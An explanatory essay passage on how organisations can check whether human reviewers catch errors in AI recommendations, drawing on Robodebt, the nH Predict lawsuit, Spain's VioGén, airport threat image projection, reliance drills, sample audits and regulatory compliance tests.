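Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year. Under the automated scheme, it sent out as many as 20,000 notices a week. The government had already budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings, and each debt contributed to them unless an official checked it carefully and cancelled it. Some staff raised concerns internally, but the scheme continued until the government conceded in late 2019 that debts based only on averaged income were unlawful.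 By then the scheme, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called "neither fair nor legal", had been used to wrongly claim about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people.

Better incentives for individual reviewers would have achieved little here, because an official who applied the scheme's rule correctly would still have approved an unlawful debt. The people who had designed the rule and promised the savings most needed a reason to look for errors.

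### The nH Predict lawsuit

The US insurer UnitedHealth faces allegations that it rewarded staff for agreeing with its nH Predict tool, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate. This was a target for 2023, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

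For a patient with an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across 100 such patients, staff could add 20 days in total, for example five extra days for each of four patients. After that, they would have to shorten one patient's stay to extend another's.

Such a target penalises every departure from the estimate, including the correct ones. In an extension of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess show that people facing such a penalty may follow a recommendation even when they know it is wrong. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, allegedly lacked the time to form a view.

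The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care. The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, on the grounds that patients won about 90% of appeals.

That figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it isn't the error rate for all refusals. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to do so. If both figures are right, appeals had shown about 0.18% of refusals to be wrong, and the true share could be anywhere from slightly above that to very high. The low appeal rate matters more for incentives. If the allegations are true, an employee would miss the target by regularly exceeding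 the estimates, but had about a 1 in 500 chance of facing an appeal after ending a patient's care too early.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide what to cover and has described the tool as a guide (WSFL, *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*). In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims against the company but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026, another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents, including records of whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

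The two sides have since argued over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices a regulator has accepted. In August 2026, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. The company's latest formal reply, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), dates from 4 September. The case was still at the stage of pleadings and evidence, so the account of targets and discipline remains an allegation.

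### A second signature with the same interest

Requiring a second signature doesn't help much if both people gain from the same decision. Suppose an office blames caseworkers four times as much for a failed override as for a failed acceptance, and two caseworkers each think there is a 70% chance that the AI wrongly recommended a refusal. Overriding would lower their expected blame only if that chance were above 80%, so both sign. Unlike in the earlier examples of dual review, where neither person noticed the error, both suspect it here and approve the refusal anyway. Hiding the first answer from the second person wouldn't change the outcome.

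Economists have studied a similar problem with bribery games, in which a player can pay an official for a favour that harms other people. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that pairs of officials who had to decide together behaved more corruptly than officials who decided alone. The pairs' messages suggest that the prospect of profit tended to outweigh concern for the people harmed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?*, were also sceptical that a second official is an effective remedy.

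A second person may deter corruption better in a real office than in a laboratory game, because officials risk prison or their careers if one reports the other. That deterrent is weaker when their shared interest is legal, such as meeting a savings target. A caseworker who approves a doubtful refusal in order to meet the target has no reason to hide it from a supervisor with the same target.

### Changing the incentives

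One remedy is to choose a second reviewer who is outside the chain of command and whose pay and promotion don't depend on the first team's results. In a benefits office, this could be someone from an appeals body whose budget doesn't grow when the office refuses claims. The reviewer also needs the power to change a decision, and should see a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as appeals, because most people who receive a wrong refusal never appeal. Like the outside expert in the Mayfield case, this reviewer could still be swayed by knowing the first decision.

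An office can also promise not to punish an override if the caseworker gave a sound reason at the time. This lowers *B* in the formula. If *B* falls from four times *A* to equal *A*, the threshold for overriding falls from 80% to 50%. But if *B* falls to zero and *A* doesn't, caseworkers have an incentive to override on the slightest doubt. The office should therefore judge both choices by whether the evidence in the file supported them.

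That standard is hard to apply fairly after something has gone wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people who know how a case turned out may judge the reasoning more harshly, even if they try not to. The manager could assess the written reasons before learning the outcome. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so the office also needs to compare overrides across groups of claimants, as Albright did for Kentucky's judges.

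Individual feedback reduced social loafing in Cymek's experiments, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. The feedback also has to cover decisions where the caseworker accepted the AI's recommendation. If caseworkers hear only about overrides that went wrong, they will learn that overriding is dangerous. Interpreting the feedback takes more than one month's results, because at a 5% error rate a monthly sample of 20 decisions contains one AI error on average, and a caseworker who misses it may just have been unlucky.

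The last remedy is to stop paying caseworkers for speed. With a bonus of €1 per claim, a caseworker who spends ten minutes on each claim earns an extra €48 in an eight-hour day, and one who spends five minutes earns an extra €96. The slower caseworker gets nothing for the additional errors they catch. A fixed salary removes this incentive, but a manager can recreate it by promoting whoever closes the most claims. Claimants still need prompt decisions, so the office has to watch its backlog, but it can monitor the team as a whole and adjust staffing in response.

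Paying caseworkers for accuracy is difficult because the office would need to know the right answer in each case. Payment also may not change their behaviour, since the professionals in the experiment ignored advice that would have earned them more money. A safer first step would be to abolish any targets for agreement with the AI, the number of refusals or money saved. This takes no extra reviewing time, and while such targets remain, the other remedies require caseworkers to act against their own interests.

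## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is a poor measure of whether review works. An office may still use it after abolishing targets for agreement, because it is easy to calculate from stored decisions. In the running example, the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, so a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 50 claims at random also agrees 95% of the time, but on average catches only two or three of the errors.

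| Reviewer | Agreement with the AI | AI errors caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 claims at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 95 |
| Running example | 92% | 30 | 68 |
| More selective | 96% | 30 | 30 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 50 |

The agreement rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. If they agree with the AI in a share *a* of cases and it is wrong in a share *e*, they catch at most (1 − *a*)/*e* of its errors. Caseworkers who agree 99% of the time override only 10 claims in 1,000, so if the AI gets 50 in 1,000 wrong, they catch at most 20% of its errors. Calculating this limit requires knowing how often the AI is wrong.

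### Spain's VioGén system

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases and concludes that they are delegating the decision to the software.

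EDPS attributes the 95% figure to this audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* confirms. The figure therefore predates the current questionnaire, which police adopted in 2019.

The figure doesn't prove that officers defer to the software. They can raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it unchanged, and this counts as agreement. Officers could have corrected every level that was too low if this happened in 5% of cases, but at most a third of them if it happened in 15%.

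Individual cases can't show which is closer to the truth. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022. Police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The case shows how serious an uncorrected error can be, but not how often officers miss one. The article also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

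Outcomes are also hard to interpret when the police do intervene because, as with cash bail in Dane County, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. In training, the police could instead give officers old case files with a risk level that experts agree is too low, and count how many officers raise it. This test would not leave anyone unprotected.

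### Threat image projection at airports

Airports test their security staff during ordinary work with threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, then learns that the threat was fictional and whether they caught it. An organisation can test its reviewers similarly by adding cases it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, to their workload.

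A screener's hit rate is the share of fictional threats they find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Earlier studies found hit rates of about 80% to 90%, and the rate at the airport in this study was 88%.

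Screeners may find real threats less often than this, because some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a good TIP score doesn't guarantee that a screener would find a real bomb.

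Hit rates also leave out false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100%, as would a caseworker who overrode every recommendation. A benefits office that seeds errors therefore also needs to include cases it knows are correct and count how many the caseworker overturns.

### Why people miss rare errors

Another reason for seeding errors is that people tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

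*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, answer "absent" faster and become less willing to answer "present". A caseworker who has seen 40 correct recommendations in a row may also stop opening the payslips. This extension is plausible, but comparing documents is a different task from searching an image.

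If the effect does carry over, caseworkers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the caseworker's detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. Missed errors still fall from 20 to 6 per 1,000 claims, so a falling detection rate is not always a reason for alarm. But experiments in which the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases may overstate how well people would detect errors in an office where it is wrong in 5%.

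The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, earlier researchers tried making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Neither method eliminated it.

Becker and colleagues had more success with seeded targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 real images contained a T. Adding 50 test images with feedback made the students better at finding the real targets, whether the test images were grouped together or inserted at random points. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the random version, every test image contained a T, which raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%.

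In their later experiments, the benefit was greatest for the type of target that appeared most often in the test images, so seeding misread payslips might not help caseworkers notice a misapplied income limit. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from feedback alone, so an office that wanted the same effect might have to seed many errors.

At the experiment's ratio of one test case to five real ones, the office would need 200 test claims for every 1,000 real ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours. If this raised the detection rate from 60% to 70%, reviewers would catch five more errors, with almost seven hours spent on test claims for each additional error. Making one claim in 100 a test takes far less time and is enough to measure the detection rate, but may do little to raise it.

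*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier study, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. An office therefore has little reason to expect seeded errors to work better than a second reviewer.

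### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an organisation deliberately makes an AI's output worse and observes whether the user follows it. Companies test their staff in a similar way with fake scam emails.

One of their examples concerns doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce and assesses the risks. It then instructs the AI to include a small but medically important error in about one email in 1,000. If a doctor tries to send one of these emails, the software blocks it and flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant on the AI. Afterwards, the organisation checks for unintended harm and talks to the doctor about the result. It might begin with a warning and require a course if the problem continues. If many doctors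 fail, it might change the review process or stop using the AI.

At that rate, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If the doctor caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 21% to 79%, which is far too wide for judging one person. A department of 100 such doctors would produce about 1,200 results a year, enough for a good estimate of how well its review works.

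A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. To show over-reliance, the organisation would need a comparison group to decide similar cases without the AI's output.

Drills can also cause harm. Staff may feel anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to an outside AI tool that the organisation doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues would never run drills in live nuclear command systems, where even a brief deception is too dangerous. A benefits office could use closed claims so that no mistake affects a claimant, but caseworkers might recognise them as tests, as some screeners do with TIP images.

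Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. The trial would also compare overall accuracy, to check for overcorrection. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command was in effect a single drill, so it couldn't show whether repeated drills make people more careful.

### Reviewing a sample afterwards

An office can also have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of finished decisions. Suppose they check 60 and find no mistakes. If 5% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, but it can't conclude that it is zero.

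If checkers find no errors in *n* decisions, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 decisions, or 50 hours of checking at ten minutes each. These figures assume that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the limit after 60 decisions with none found is about 8%.

A caseworker who misses many errors can also produce a clean sample. In the running example, the caseworker accepts about 922 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A sample of 60 accepted recommendations has about a 27% chance of containing no errors, even though the caseworker misses 40% of the AI's mistakes. To see how caseworkers handled 100 real AI errors, the office would have to re-examine about 2,000 claims, which would take 333 hours. Having caseworkers review 100 seeded errors takes about 17 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

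Samples are still useful because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. The office should sample overrides separately, since a sample of 60 from all 1,000 decisions would include only four or five overrides. In the running example, 48 of the 78 overrides are wrong.

As EDPS points out, a later review comes too late to prevent harm. A family may already have lost its home by the time someone finds that the office wrongly refused its claim. People outside the sample get no check, and the sample may miss problems that affect a small group. If 5% of claimants have foreign payslips, a sample of 60 will include about three of them. Even if all three decisions are right, the error rate for that group could be as high as 63%.

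EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system has low confidence. When checkers find that the AI misread one type of payslip, the office should also search for every other claim that includes that type. This would help some of the people whose claims were not in the sample.

### What logs can show

Logs cover every case and can record how long a caseworker spent on a claim, which documents they opened and in what order, and what reasons they gave. A caseworker who never opened the payslip can't have compared it with the AI's summary, and if they opened it only after accepting the recommendation, it can't have influenced that decision. Identical reasons on hundreds of different claims suggest copying.

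Other patterns are harder to interpret. A caseworker can open a document without reading it, and a quick decision may be reasonable on a simple claim. The office can use seeded errors to find out which patterns predict missed errors. For example, if caseworkers who open the payslip catch 80% of seeded misreadings and the others catch 5%, an unopened payslip is a useful warning sign. If caseworkers who spend longer on a claim catch no more errors, time per claim is a poor measure of careful review.

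Detailed logs also show when someone takes a break or starts working more slowly, and managers may be tempted to use them for other purposes. Caseworkers who feel watched may leave documents open to look thorough, which makes the logs less informative. Watching people can also help. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video-recording people as they searched improved overall detection, though it didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect.

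An office can make monitoring less intrusive by collecting only what it needs, deleting it after a fixed period and giving managers results for the whole team. Each caseworker could still see their own results privately, since individual feedback helped prevent loafing in Cymek's experiments. Staff should know in advance that the office runs tests, but not which cases are tests.

### Institutionalised distrust

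An office that tests its own reviewers may be tempted to hide bad results. The legal scholar Johann Laux addressed this kind of problem in a 2023 article, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. His proposal draws on the idea that democracies earn trust by designing institutions as if officials might be mistaken, biased or self-interested. EDPS lists his six principles, which a benefits office could apply as follows:

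| Principle | What it requires | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A detailed report on why the organisation needs the system and what it expects from it | The office reports the AI's error rate before using it |
| Periodic mandates | Time limits or rotation for supervisory roles | New auditors take over every two years |
| Collective decision-making | Several people or bodies take part in oversight | An appeals body and a claimants' group help assess test results |
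| Limited institutional competence | A narrow mandate for each oversight body | The team that audits decisions can't set savings targets |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can challenge the organisation in court | A claimant can sue over a wrongful refusal |
| Transparency | The organisation discloses how oversight works and how well it performs | The office publishes detection and false override rates |

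According to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Spain's interior ministry did not approve Eticas' 2018 proposal for a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén, the police's risk assessment system. Without the system's data, Eticas couldn't measure how often officers corrected a risk level that was too low.

Laux acknowledges that the principles don't guarantee good oversight. EDPS adds that they may not work if the organisation's norms are biased. Collective decision-making has the same weakness as dual review if the people making the decision share the same training and interests.

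### Checklists and practical tests

Regulators will have to decide how to check whether oversight is as effective as the AI Act requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers supervise the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice and correctly override its errors.

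A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial would have met a checklist's training requirement, but their training didn't protect them from flawed advice. Empirical tests measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they require time and expertise. Their results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled whether an organisation should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

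The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. An organisation with excellent paperwork and poor reviewers could pass the checklist without being tested. A regulator could instead include test results in the checklist, asking for the detection rate on 100 seeded errors and the false override rate on 100 correct cases. If reviewers caught 60 of the errors, the true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish real review from routine approval.

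The paper identifies a risk that an organisation will defend whatever it did as the best possible option. Setting the standard in advance would also make this harder. But a fixed pass mark would give the organisation a reason to plant errors that are easy to catch, so an outside body should choose the test cases. Small organisations might need to share a set of cases to keep the work manageable.

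### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Seeded errors and later reviews both depend on someone knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that no one can know this for court judgments, because no standard outside the legal process determines whether a judgment is correct. An appeal can overturn a judgment, but an appeal is also a legal procedure. Decisions about fairness, such as the earlier hiring example, raise a similar problem.

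An organisation can still test the factual parts of these decisions. If an AI summary gives the wrong date or cites a case that doesn't exist, a judge should notice, whatever the right judgment may be.

A test can also measure how much the AI influences people without determining which decision is correct. Suppose 200 caseworkers assess the same application for a discretionary hardship payment in a training exercise. The software randomly shows half of them a recommendation to grant it and the other half a recommendation to refuse. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second grant the payment, the choice of recommendation changed the grant rate by 25 percentage points.

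This result wouldn't show which decision was better. The office could give a third group the application without a recommendation to see how much caseworkers disagree on their own. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for decisions that call for discretion. If caseworkers with the same criteria and no AI advice still split evenly, the office needs to clarify its policy before it can judge whether caseworkers review the AI's recommendations well.
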